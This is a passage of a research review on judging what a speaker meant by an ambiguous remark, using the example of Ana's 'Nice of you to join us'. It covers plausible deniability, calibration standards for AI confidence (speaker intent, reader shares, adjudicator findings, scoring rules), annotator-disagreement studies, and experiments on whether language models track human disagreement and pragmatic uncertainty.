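A denial is also stronger evidence when the speaker would probably have admitted to the meaning if they had intended it. Suppose Ben asks Ana privately whether she meant a reproach, in a team where half the people who meant one would say so. Her denial then lowers the estimated probability that she meant it from 50% to 34%. Mazzarella notes that hearers take a speaker's past honesty into account, and this example helps explain why they should. It also gives a mediator a reason to ask where the speaker has little to lose by admitting it.

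Ana's explanation may matter more than her denial itself. Someone can check "I type that to everyone who joins" against the chat history. If the history supports her claim, the observer should count that evidence once, without giving her extra credit for a convincing explanation. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in Peet's earlier *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* (2015), argues that people can suspect someone of lying about their own intentions but can't refute the lie. That seems right about proof, but other evidence can still make such a lie very likely or very unlikely.

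Some replies that sound like denials don't address intent. Odermatt and Oswald summarise work by Boogaart and colleagues, who distinguish plain denials, claims to have meant something else, appeals to mitigating circumstances, and attacks on the accuser's right to judge. Ana comes close to conceding the reproach if she says "I'd had an awful morning", but she leaves open what she meant if she says "You're hardly one to talk about manners". Summarising either reply as "Ana denied it" loses useful evidence.

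### The hearer's testimony

The same test applies to Ben. His statement that he heard a reproach is good evidence of what he understood. It is weaker evidence of Ana's intention the more often people in his position would hear a reproach when nobody meant one.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of latecomers would object to these words if they were meant as a reproach, and 40% would if they were meant as a greeting. Ben's objection then doubles the odds that Ana meant a reproach, raising an estimate of 50% to 67%. That is a bigger shift than Ana's denial produced, but only because the example assumes that most people who get a friendly greeting don't complain.

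An AI system has to be careful here because it usually hears about a remark only after someone has objected. If its starting estimate of 50% came from disputed remarks, that estimate already includes the effect of an objection, and raising it because Ben complained would count his complaint twice.

Ben can be honest and still be wrong, since readers are often far too confident that they have recognised a writer's tone. He may also have a motive to misread Ana. *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* describes someone whose partner mentions going to a café for coffee. The listener chooses to take this to mean that the partner is going now, as an excuse to drink the last of the coffee at home. Likewise, if Ben expects criticism for being late, he may find it convenient to discuss Ana's rudeness instead.

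The most useful part of Ben's account, like Ana's, may be something others can check. Perhaps he points out that Ana complained in another channel that morning about people joining late. If such a complaint is four times as likely when she meant a reproach, the estimate rises from 13% back to 38%. Multiplying the evidence like this assumes that the items are independent once we know what Ana meant. For example, five colleagues who all heard about the incident from Ben shouldn't count as five witnesses.

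### When the hearer knows but cannot make it stick

Peet describes a powerful executive who stands uncomfortably close to a young intern, makes a remark with a clear lewd implication and winks. The intern knows exactly what he means, and nothing he could say would give her reason to doubt it. But he can deny it with a far-fetched story, and she would suffer socially if she pressed the matter. A colleague with as much power as the executive could have held him to account on the same evidence.

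Peet calls this "implausible deniability", because what protects the executive is his power. The driver's case is different. The officer may be nearly certain that he is hinting at a bribe, but she can't rule out that he is one of the few people naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside. Peet compares this to a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict one on that basis. On this view, blaming someone requires knowledge, not just a high probability. Peet assumes this principle more than he argues for it, and a reader who rejects it will think the officer may blame the driver.

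If the principle is right, it limits what an AI system's confidence can justify. Suppose a system is 90% confident that Ana meant a reproach solely because 90% of people who type those words to latecomers mean one. Like the rodeo evidence, this figure describes a group, not Ana in particular. It could justify asking her about the remark, but it would be a poor basis for a reprimand.

For a neutral third party, a failed complaint is weak evidence that the speaker was innocent. In the intern's case, the executive would probably escape blame whether or not he meant the remark lewdly. If the intern drops the matter, that is weak evidence too, because interns who are right about such a remark have much the same reasons to drop it as interns who are wrong.

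But the third party can't simply adopt the intern's certainty. Peet stipulates that she knows what the speaker meant. In a real dispute, a hearer who had misunderstood might sincerely say she knew too, so the third party has to ask what the hearer observed, such as where the speaker stood, whether he winked and what he had said to her before.

A transcript would contain none of this. Mazzarella reports Lee and Pinker's related suggestion that a denial that doesn't fool the hearer may still convince people who weren't there, because they lack the tone of voice, facial expression and shared background. A summariser or moderator that sees only text is in the same position. It may find the executive's denial plausible because the transcript leaves out the evidence against it, so it should be less confident in that judgment. If it treated every unproven reading as improbable, it would favour the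 people who are hardest to challenge.

### Being answerable for a remark one didn't intend

Even if the observer puts the chance that Ana meant a reproach at 13%, she may still be accountable for the remark if she should have foreseen how it would look. Her denial does little to settle whether she should have foreseen that, although it may reveal a relevant fact, such as that she didn't know Ben was in trouble for being late.

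The reverse can happen too. Ana may have meant a mild reproach of a kind that nobody on her team would hold against her.

People seem to partly separate the two questions. In the experiments, a denial changed what they thought the speaker meant but not how much they blamed the speaker. The law sometimes separates them too. An AI system that gives a single score for whether a remark was "hostile" can't separate them. If it raises the score from 13% to 60% because Ben was badly hurt, it misreports what Ana probably intended. If it leaves the score at 13%, a manager may conclude that Ben had nothing to complain about. The system could instead report that Ana probably meant no reproach but should have expected Ben to hear one.

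## What should a stated confidence be measured against when readers disagree?

If an AI system rates a remark "60% likely to be an insult", the 60% might be the chance that the writer meant an insult, the share of readers who would hear one, or the chance that a moderator would decide it was one. The stated confidence should be measured against whichever of these it is presented as estimating.

### Three standards

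Suppose a system gives each remark *x* a confidence *q(x)* that it is an insult. To test the system on speaker intent, researchers need an author label for every remark. Let *I(x)* be 1 if the author reports having meant an insult, and 0 otherwise. The system is calibrated about intent if, at every confidence level *c*,

$$P\big(I(x)=1 \mid q(x)=c\big)=c$$

Of the remarks the system rates as 70% likely to be meant as insults, about 70% should come from authors who did mean an insult. Researchers can check this only over many remarks.

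To test the system on readers, researchers first have to name a group *G*, such as the employees of one company. If π<sub>G</sub>(*x*) is the share of that group who would hear an insult in the remark, the condition is

$$q(x)=\pi_G(x)\quad\text{for each remark } x$$

This condition applies to a single remark, unlike the condition for intent. If a system estimates that 60% of Ana's colleagues would hear a reproach in "Nice of you to join us", someone can check the figure by asking them.

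An adjudicator is anyone with the authority to settle the matter by applying a rule, such as a moderator, an appeals board or a tribunal. Let *F<sub>R</sub>(x)* be 1 if the adjudicator finds an insult under rule *R*. The system is calibrated about the adjudicator if

$$P\big(F_R(x)=1 \mid q(x)=c\big)=c$$

Here the confidence is a forecast of someone's decision, and it changes when the rule does.

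These standards can produce very different results for the same remarks. Suppose a system rates each of 100 posts as 60% likely to be an insult. In each post, 60% of readers hear an insult, but only 40 of the 100 writers meant one.

| Measured against | Correct figure | Error of a system that says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader distribution | 60% | None |
| Speaker intent | 40% | 20 points |
| Adjudicator whose rule bans posts that most readers find insulting | 100% | 40 points |
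| Adjudicator who requires proof of intent, and finds it in 25 posts | 25% | 35 points |

If 60% of readers take a message as an insult, a system can accurately report that share. But if it tells a manager that there is a 60% chance the author meant an insult, it mistakes a fact about readers for a fact about the author.

Author labels are also an imperfect measure of intent, because authors can misreport what they meant. If 40 of 100 authors meant an insult but 10 of them deny it, the labels will show 30 insults, and a system that matches the labels perfectly will report 30% when the true rate is 40%.

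A model's prediction is also ambiguous when it spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. It might mean that people would divide evenly, or that the prediction is uninformed and nobody should trust it. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) discuss this ambiguity in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. They recommend using the predicted distribution for variation among people and representing the model's chance of being wrong separately. A system following this advice might estimate that 60% of Ana's colleagues would hear a reproach, and add that the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80% because it has little data on how they talk.

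### The trouble with majority labels

Many datasets use none of these standards. Several annotators label each text, and the dataset keeps only the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that measuring calibration against such labels makes no sense when people genuinely disagree.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions made with similar confidence, without squaring it. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that match the majority label. With *n<sub>m</sub>* of the *N* predictions in bin *m*,

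$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

When readers disagree, a system that predicts exactly how they divide will get a poor calibration score if it is scored against the majority label. If 60% of readers hear a remark as a reproach, the system predicts "reproach" with 60% confidence. The majority label is also "reproach", so the prediction counts as correct. The same happens with every other remark, so the system is right 100% of the time but less than 100% confident. To get a perfect score, it would have to assign 100% confidence to "reproach", even though 40% of readers take the remark differently.

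Baan and colleagues showed that a system can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't match how people's judgments are split. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences. A system that gave the exact share of people who chose each answer had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had a lower error of 0.14, even though it matched the majority only 74% of the time. A standard adjustment to RoBERTa's confidence then reduced its calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

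Scoring a model against labels rounded to yes or no can make accurate confidence look wrong, and more data doesn't fix this. In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) simulated a model that always gave the true probability and scored it against rounded labels. Its calibration error was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 examples. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that fitting a model's confidence to majority labels can make it worse at predicting individual annotators' labels. In their artificial example, the error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, while the error against labels drawn from individual annotators rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

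Whether most readers would hear a reproach in a remark is a sensible question, and a system that knows the share is 60% should be nearly certain that the answer is yes. But a majority label comes from a particular panel of annotators. If 60% of all readers would hear a reproach, a random panel of five will have a majority for "reproach" about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The right confidence in the majority label therefore depends on how many annotators the researchers hired, which has nothing to do with the remark. Calibration against a majority is well defined only if someone fixes the size of the panel and the system forecasts that panel's vote.

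### Scores that reward the true share

A better approach is to score the system against individual votes with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score than they get by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

Squared error has this property. Let *p* be the true share of readers who hear a reproach, *q* the system's stated share, and *Y* the vote of a randomly chosen reader, with 1 for reproach and 0 for anything else. The expected squared error is

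$$E\big[(q-Y)^2\big]=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The system can't change *p*(1 − *p*), so it minimizes its expected error by stating *q* = *p*, which makes the other term zero. When 60% of readers interpret a message as a reproach, stating 60% gives an expected error of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

The unavoidable part, *p*(1 − *p*), is the variance of the votes. It measures how much readers disagree, but not which reading they favour. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance. If a system only flags Ana's message as "contested", users can't tell whether most people in the workplace hear a reproach or a greeting.

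Absolute error looks similar but rewards a different answer. If *p* is the share of readers who choose a label and *q* is the system's stated confidence in it, the expected error against a single vote is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. With *p* at 60%, the expected error is 0.48 for a system that says 60% and 0.40 for one that says 100%, so the measure favours overconfidence in the majority label. Baan and colleagues call their measure, which uses absolute distance, a proper scoring rule. Their measure reaches zero at the true shares when researchers know the full distribution, but it loses this advantage when they have only one vote per remark.

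Single votes are otherwise good enough for testing calibration, because calibration error compares the stated confidence with the average vote in each bin. If the true share of positive votes is 51% for each of many remarks, about 51% of the sampled votes will be positive. The error of a model that says 51% therefore shrinks towards zero, while a model that says 99% is off by 48 points. Leznik mistakenly suggests in one passage that calibration error against single votes would favour the model that says 99%, but acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the error of the model that says 51% disappears in large samples.

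Averaging can hide errors about individual remarks. Suppose a system is 60% confident in its reading of each of two remarks, and the true shares of readers who agree are 30% and 90%. The system is off by 30 points on each remark, but because the shares average 60%, any measure that averages over a bin, including the one Leznik proposes, gives it a perfect score. Detecting these errors requires comparing the confidence with the share for each remark separately, which takes many readers per remark.

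A proper scoring rule also doesn't determine what the system should be right about, so researchers have to decide that before they score it. For each of the 100 posts, the same rule makes 60% the best answer when the labels come from readers' votes and 40% when they come from the authors.

### Why readers disagree

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise that a majority vote would remove. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They asked people to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After screening, they had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

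If readers disagreed only because some of them made mistakes about a single true answer, their judgments should form one cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether a one-cluster model or one that allowed several clusters better predicted ten judgments they had held back. Most sentence pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. For example, people divided over whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. Adding more annotators would not have removed such disagreements.

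Disagreement also persisted when people had more context. In a further experiment, people judged single words, full sentences or whole paragraphs, and the variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people rely on shared default meanings when they know little and draw their own inferences when they know more. Because the paragraphs were also more tiring to read, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory. It is still a reason to doubt that Ana's colleagues would agree about her message if they saw the whole chat log.

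Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected the annotations in ChaosNLI for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. For two of its three parts, they chose sentence pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each pair. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs in one part and 32% in the other. In one case, three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators thought she might or might not be.

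These were deliberately close calls, so the majority would change much less often in the full datasets. But close calls are what matter in disputes, and five people are too few to settle them. When 60% of readers favour one of two readings, most of a panel of five will favour the other 32% of the time by chance. The standard error of the panel's estimate of that 60% share is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a panel of 100.

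Both studies concern plain descriptive sentences, and neither asked what a speaker meant. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, come closer to everyday quarrels. They examined tweets about covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter that five annotators had labelled as offensive or not. For 1,518 tweets on which the annotators had split three to two, a linguist judged the most likely cause:

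| Likely cause | Tweets | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 66% | A swear word that offends some people and not others |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 20% | Sarcasm or a metaphor |
| Missing information | 218 | 14% | One tweet taken out of a longer thread |
| Carelessness | 2 | 0.1% | A harmless remark about art marked as offensive |

The linguist had to guess these causes from the text, and a second linguist who checked 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first. Disagreement over about 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause. Carelessness was probably rare because the dataset's creators had already screened out poor annotators.

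How confident a system should be depends on why readers disagree. If information is missing, the system can ask for it. If the wording is ambiguous, it should report more than one reading. But when the cause is subjectivity, readers may agree about what the writer meant. Ana's colleagues might all think that she was teasing Ben but split 50–50 over whether that was acceptable. A system that treated this split as doubt about her intention would report uncertainty that none of them had. Subjectivity would probably cause less disagreement among annotators asked what a writer meant than among those asked whether a tweet is offensive, but Sandri and colleagues didn't test this.

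Asking the same person twice can help separate these causes. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing annotators' agreement with one another to their agreement with their own earlier answers. If Ben's colleagues give the same answers a month later, their differences probably reflect settled views. If many change their answers, the remark may be ambiguous or they may have been guessing.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

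How much annotators disagree also depends on what researchers ask them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion, another applied detailed guidelines, and the last applied a short definition of hate speech. Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

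| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines increased agreement, while a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions. A system can therefore make a calibrated forecast of an adjudicator's finding much more easily when the rule is detailed. If a platform bans "hostile" messages and says little more, moderators will apply their personal opinions, and a system that learns from their decisions will learn those opinions.

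High agreement doesn't show that the findings are right about intent or about readers. If guidelines required every moderator to treat "Nice of you to join us" as a reproach whenever someone is late, the moderators would agree nearly every time, but Ana might still have meant a greeting. When annotators are supposed to follow guidelines, Röttger and colleagues regard disagreement as a sign that the annotators have misapplied them or that the guidelines are inadequate. But disagreement between people who are giving their own opinions may be what the researchers want to record.

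### Which readers?

A distribution of readers' judgments always comes from some group, and groups can differ. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and other research in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random social media comments that way. How much groups differ can also depend on the topic. In another study they cite, people in eight countries differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language was, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. In a study of sarcasm that Oprea and Magdy describe, Indian and American annotators disagreed more with each other than with annotators from their own country.

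An average across all readers may not describe any group of them well. Suppose a company has two offices of equal size, and 90% of the London office but only 30% of the other would read Ana's message as a reproach. The company-wide share is 60%, which is a poor guide to either office. Baan and colleagues list this problem among the main obstacles to estimating how people would label a text, along with the scarcity of datasets that have many labels per item and the difficulty of telling real disagreement from error. If everyone who will read the message works in London, the system should report the London figure.

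Newer datasets keep each annotator's votes, so researchers can calculate such figures. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions have asked teams to predict annotators' disagreements since 2021. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the four datasets used in the third competition, held in 2025. Two of them contain remarks that people might take in different ways. MultiPICo has 18,778 online posts with replies in nine languages, and annotators judged whether each reply was ironic. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has about 7,000 English responses to imagined situations.

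Teams in the competition could predict the share of annotators who chose each label, the label each individual would choose, or both. The three best teams predicted individuals first and then added up the results. For the winning team, examples of how an annotator had labelled earlier texts improved predictions greatly, but the annotator's demographic details hardly helped. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. On this evidence, a system predicting how Ben will take a message might learn more from his reactions to previous messages than from his age or gender. But all the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these methods work for new people.

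The choice of measure still matters. For MultiPICo, the organisers scored systems by absolute distance from the observed shares, and each item had only about five annotators. If 90% of readers would call a reply ironic, all five annotators will do so 59% of the time. A system that correctly estimates the share at 90% will therefore get its best expected score by reporting 100%. Under squared error, its best answer would have been 90%.

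### Does a split panel mean that the remark was unclear?

When readers divide evenly over a remark, there is a 50% chance that the speaker meant each reading only if the readers' division matches how often speakers mean each one. There is little reason to expect a match, because annotators usually don't know the speaker or the hearer, what happened between them before, or what either has at stake.

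A panel can therefore disagree about a remark that was clear to both parties. Suppose "Nice of you to join us" had been a running joke between Ana and Ben ever since he said it to her when she arrived an hour late. A panel that saw only the message might split evenly, even though neither Ana nor Ben doubted what it meant.

Readers can also agree and be wrong. If Ana writes "Great work, as always" after Ben has botched his third report in a row, strangers who don't know about the reports may all take it as praise. Polling 1,000 such strangers instead of ten would make the estimate of how they read the message ten times as precise, but it wouldn't bring that estimate any closer to what Ana meant.

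Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021), in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, provide some evidence of the gap between people involved in a situation and outsiders. They used 2,000 posts from TalkLife, an online support forum where users choose a category such as "Bullying" or "Family" for their own posts. Five students sorted the posts into the same categories. The researchers left out posts containing the word "bully" because those would have made the task too easy.

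Models trained on the authors' categories found more of the bullying posts than models trained on the students' labels. The latter were right more often when they flagged a post, because they tended to pick out obvious cases, but they missed posts that referred to bullying only indirectly. The authors were describing what others had done to them, so the study doesn't show how well outsiders judge a bully's intentions. Some authors may also have chosen a category loosely. But the study does show that a system can miss what the people who labeled its data missed.

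Readers' votes are still evidence about intent, provided that researchers find out how much they are worth. If *s* is the share of readers who hear an insult, the system needs to estimate

$$P\big(I(x)=1 \mid \pi_G(x)=s\big)$$

A stated confidence should be measured against the proportion of authors who meant an insult among remarks that divide readers in the same way. In the example of the 100 posts, this proportion is 40% when *s* is 60%. Finding it requires labels from the authors themselves, because readers' votes can't reveal it, however many are collected. In Oprea and Magdy's tweet dataset, authors had meant sarcasm in only 55% of the cases where most outsiders saw it.

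The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus could help researchers estimate in more detail how often writers meant sarcasm when observers were divided, and how often unanimous observers were wrong. Writers rated how sarcastic their own responses were on a six-point scale, and four to six observers also rated each response. But the situations were imaginary, so the writers and their supposed listeners had no shared history for the observers to miss. Observers would probably be less accurate about messages between people like Ana and Ben, who have worked together for years.

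## Do language models notice that a remark is open to several readings?

If Ana's colleagues would split 60–40 over what "Nice of you to join us" meant, an AI system that advises Ben should reflect that split. It can do so only if something in its output varies with how much people disagree about a remark. Researchers have looked for this in a model's stated confidence, in how much its answers vary when they repeat a question, and in its direct estimates of how people would divide. These measures usually correlate weakly with human disagreement, and sometimes not at all.

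### Does a model's confidence follow human disagreement?

In the most recent test, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), models that were current in September 2026 classified 498 written requests by politeness. Five people had already rated each request on a scale from 1 to 25, and the standard deviation of their ratings measures how much they disagreed. Each model chose a label and gave its confidence in it. If confidence followed human disagreement, it would be lower for requests whose ratings varied more, so confidence and standard deviation would be negatively correlated.

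For the six models compared this way, the Spearman correlations ranged from +0.03 to +0.14. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.) Claude Opus 5 had the highest correlation, so it was slightly more confident about the requests that divided people. The only other statistically significant correlation was Claude Sonnet 5's, at about +0.10, and it would not remain significant after correcting for six tests.

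Opus 5's confidence was nevertheless well calibrated on these requests. It chose the dataset's label 65% of the time, and its expected calibration error was only 0.046. Confidence can be well calibrated here without tracking disagreement between raters, because Opus 5 was about as accurate on requests that divided people as on those they agreed about (the correlation was −0.03). A user would therefore learn little from the model's confidence about whether the next reader would see the request differently.

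With only five ratings, an estimate of how much people disagree is typically off by about a third, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Some of the spread may also reflect habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. But neither problem would easily turn a strong negative correlation into a slightly positive one.

Good calibration on one kind of judgment also doesn't guarantee it on another. Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. Its calibration error on the politeness task was 0.101. On another task, it judged whether replies in peer-support conversations explored the other person's situation strongly, weakly or not at all. Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the replies, but only 38% of those judgments were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Ibrahim and Zaki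 recommend checking confidence against a small labelled sample for every new kind of judgment.

A model's uncertainty might show up in its answers even if it doesn't show up in its stated confidence. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four small or inexpensive models to name the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments, and repeated the question 40 times per comment. Three to five people had labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers measured how divided the answers were by their entropy,

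$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers that name emotion *k*. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree, 1 when they split evenly between two emotions and 2 when they split evenly among four. A 60–40 split gives 0.97.

The correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the entropy of a model's answers was between 0.20 and 0.24. This means that in roughly 58% of randomly chosen pairs of comments, people disagree more about the comment on which the model's answers vary more, compared with 50% expected by chance.

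Making the models more random didn't solve this. Inoshita and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's answers. Higher temperatures brought the overall mix of answers closer to people's. But for GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation stayed near 0.21 at every setting, so its answers became more varied, but not especially on the comments that divided people.

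The models matched people best on emotions that have telltale words. For gratitude, the correlation between how often people and models chose the label ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 across models. For approval, which readers more often have to infer from context, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.15. Ana's message is closer to the approval case, because its only emotional word is "nice" and the dispute is over whether she meant it. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. An adviser with the same tendency would be more likely to support Ben's reading.

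Larger models might do better, but size is probably not the main obstacle. A version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, reached a correlation of 0.47 after training on people's labels for this dataset. The comparison is imperfect because RoBERTa gives probabilities directly, while the other models had to answer repeatedly. But the result still shows that the comments contain clues to human disagreement that the four newer models missed.

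### Asking a model how people would divide

Collecting repeated answers may also be a poor way to find out what a model can predict. Ni and colleagues compared this method with asking the model directly what share of annotators would choose a label. They scored both by variance correlation, which measures whether texts with higher predicted variance in annotators' votes also have higher actual variance. Asking directly scored better in 95% of 120 matched comparisons.

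Even so, the scores were modest and varied by subject. When the models predicted disagreement about hate speech, the variance correlation averaged between 0.36 and 0.42 across model sizes, depending on the prompt and the type of reasoning. For disagreement about whether a post expressed an "ambiguous" emotion, it averaged between 0.06 and 0.12.

Ni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning helps. They tested ordinary chat models, which developers tune on people's ratings of answers, both with and without instructions to reason step by step. They also tested models that had learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. For each dataset they picked out contested texts, on which between a third and a half of the annotators had chosen the minority label, and measured the average gap between the predicted and true shares. Averaging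 their published results over five datasets, for prompts without worked examples, gives the following:

| How the estimate was produced | Average error on contested texts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model answering at once | 26 points |
| Ordinary model reasoning step by step | 21 points |
| Model trained on problems with checkable answers | 25 points |
| Answering 50% every time | At most 17 points |

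Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models. Ni and colleagues conclude that training models on checkable answers makes them worse at predicting disagreement. On contested texts, models trained this way did worse than ordinary ones in 82% of matched comparisons. Their average results were less negative. Without worked examples in the prompt, they did worse than ordinary models reasoning step by step on all five datasets, but better than ordinary models answering immediately on four of them. They lost most of that advantage when the prompt included examples.

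A more serious problem for all the models is that they did worse than a system that always answered 50%, shown in the last row of the table. Since the true share for every contested text lay between a third and two thirds, that system could never be off by more than 17 points. The models did worse because they often predicted a clear majority where there wasn't one. The constant answer has an unfair advantage, because it relies on someone having already selected the contested texts, but its success still shows how far the models were from recognising an even split.

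To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. A model that took the first approach to Ana's message would look for the correct reading and then predict that most people would find it. Longer reasoning rarely improved the reasoning models' predictions.

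The best models are now much better than these, so the errors may be smaller today. The three studies also asked annotators somewhat different questions from Ana's. Annotators judged whether posts were hateful, what emotion they expressed, how polite they were or which chatbot answer was more helpful, but not what a writer had meant.

### Are models less sure of what they infer?

Ben's reading depends on something Ana didn't say, so a model should be less certain of it than of her literal words. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction, using a game in which a model follows instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions are complete, while others leave out a colour or a number. For instance, after building a stack of three green blocks, the model may be told to "build a yellow stack" without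 being told how high. The natural inference is that the new stack should also have three blocks.

Two imaginary speakers give the instructions. Pragmatic Pia leaves something out only when the natural inference is right. Literal Lisa's words are always true, but the natural inference is wrong in eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. After every attempt, the model receives feedback on what the speaker wanted, so it can learn that Lisa's literal words are reliable but inferences from them are not. This applies Grice's point that context can cancel what a remark suggests without changing its literal meaning.

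In the first experiment, the models rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each attempt. All three were less certain about incomplete instructions than about complete ones. With complete instructions, their ratings averaged above 3.85 for both speakers. With incomplete ones, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were noticeably less certain when Lisa was speaking than when the other speaker was, while Claude Opus 4.5's ratings hardly differed between the two.

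In the second experiment, the models could ask one question before building, and they always got a correct answer. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If *c* is the chance that the natural inference is right, building without asking earns 20*c* − 10 points on average, while asking first earns 5. Asking is therefore the better choice whenever *c* is below 75%. With Pia, *c* is 100%, so asking wastes 5 points. With Lisa, it is about 33%, so building without asking loses 3.3 points on average. A good player would soon stop asking Pia questions and ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

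| Model | Drop in certainty with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models played this way. GPT-5.1 had adjusted its certainty the most in the first experiment, but it asked Lisa no questions and lost about eight points on each of her incomplete instructions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything that was missing, which was right for Lisa but wasteful for Pia. In a pilot where questions carried no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. They could evidently tell when something was missing but were poor at judging when it was worth asking about.

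Bila and colleagues contrast this with people. The half of participants who ever asked questions did so in 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's, although nobody answered them. The difference is in the right direction, but they also asked often in Pia's trials.

The results probably make language models in general look better than they are. Bila and colleagues dropped Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 after the pilot because their certainty stayed at the maximum even when instructions were incomplete. The game is also easier than a real dispute, in which nobody reveals the speaker's intention after each guess. Still, an adviser faces a similar choice with Ben. It should ask how Ana usually greets people if it knows nothing about her, but another question adds little once it has seen her greet 50 colleagues with the same phrase.

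### Intent that doesn't reach the answer

GPT-5.1's certainty changed depending on who was speaking in one experiment, but its questions did not in the other. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a similar gap by looking inside smaller models. In each message, someone shared a thing they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either appreciation or criticism. The two versions ended with the same words and differed only in an earlier clause, which said, for example, that the sender was proud of it or wanted blunt comments.

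Kwon then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input, to tell the two versions apart. The probe made no errors in any of the six open models, even on phrasings that were not in its training data. A classifier that used only the words in the message was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. When the sender only hinted at what they wanted, by mentioning a birthday present for their mother or an item for a portfolio, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time. The classifier that used only the words was right 65% of the time.

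The models' replies were less reliable. When senders wanted appreciation, three of the six models held back from offering feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. For one of the weaker models, an explicit instruction raised the figure from 65% to 93%, but a vague suggestion to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. Adjusting that model's activations along a direction the probe had found raised the figure to 98%.

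Kwon takes this as evidence that the models represent intent but often fail to use it. The adjustment supports that view because it changed the replies without changing the message. But in two of the three weaker models, the adjustment also removed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly asked for, so it may work partly by suppressing feedback in general.

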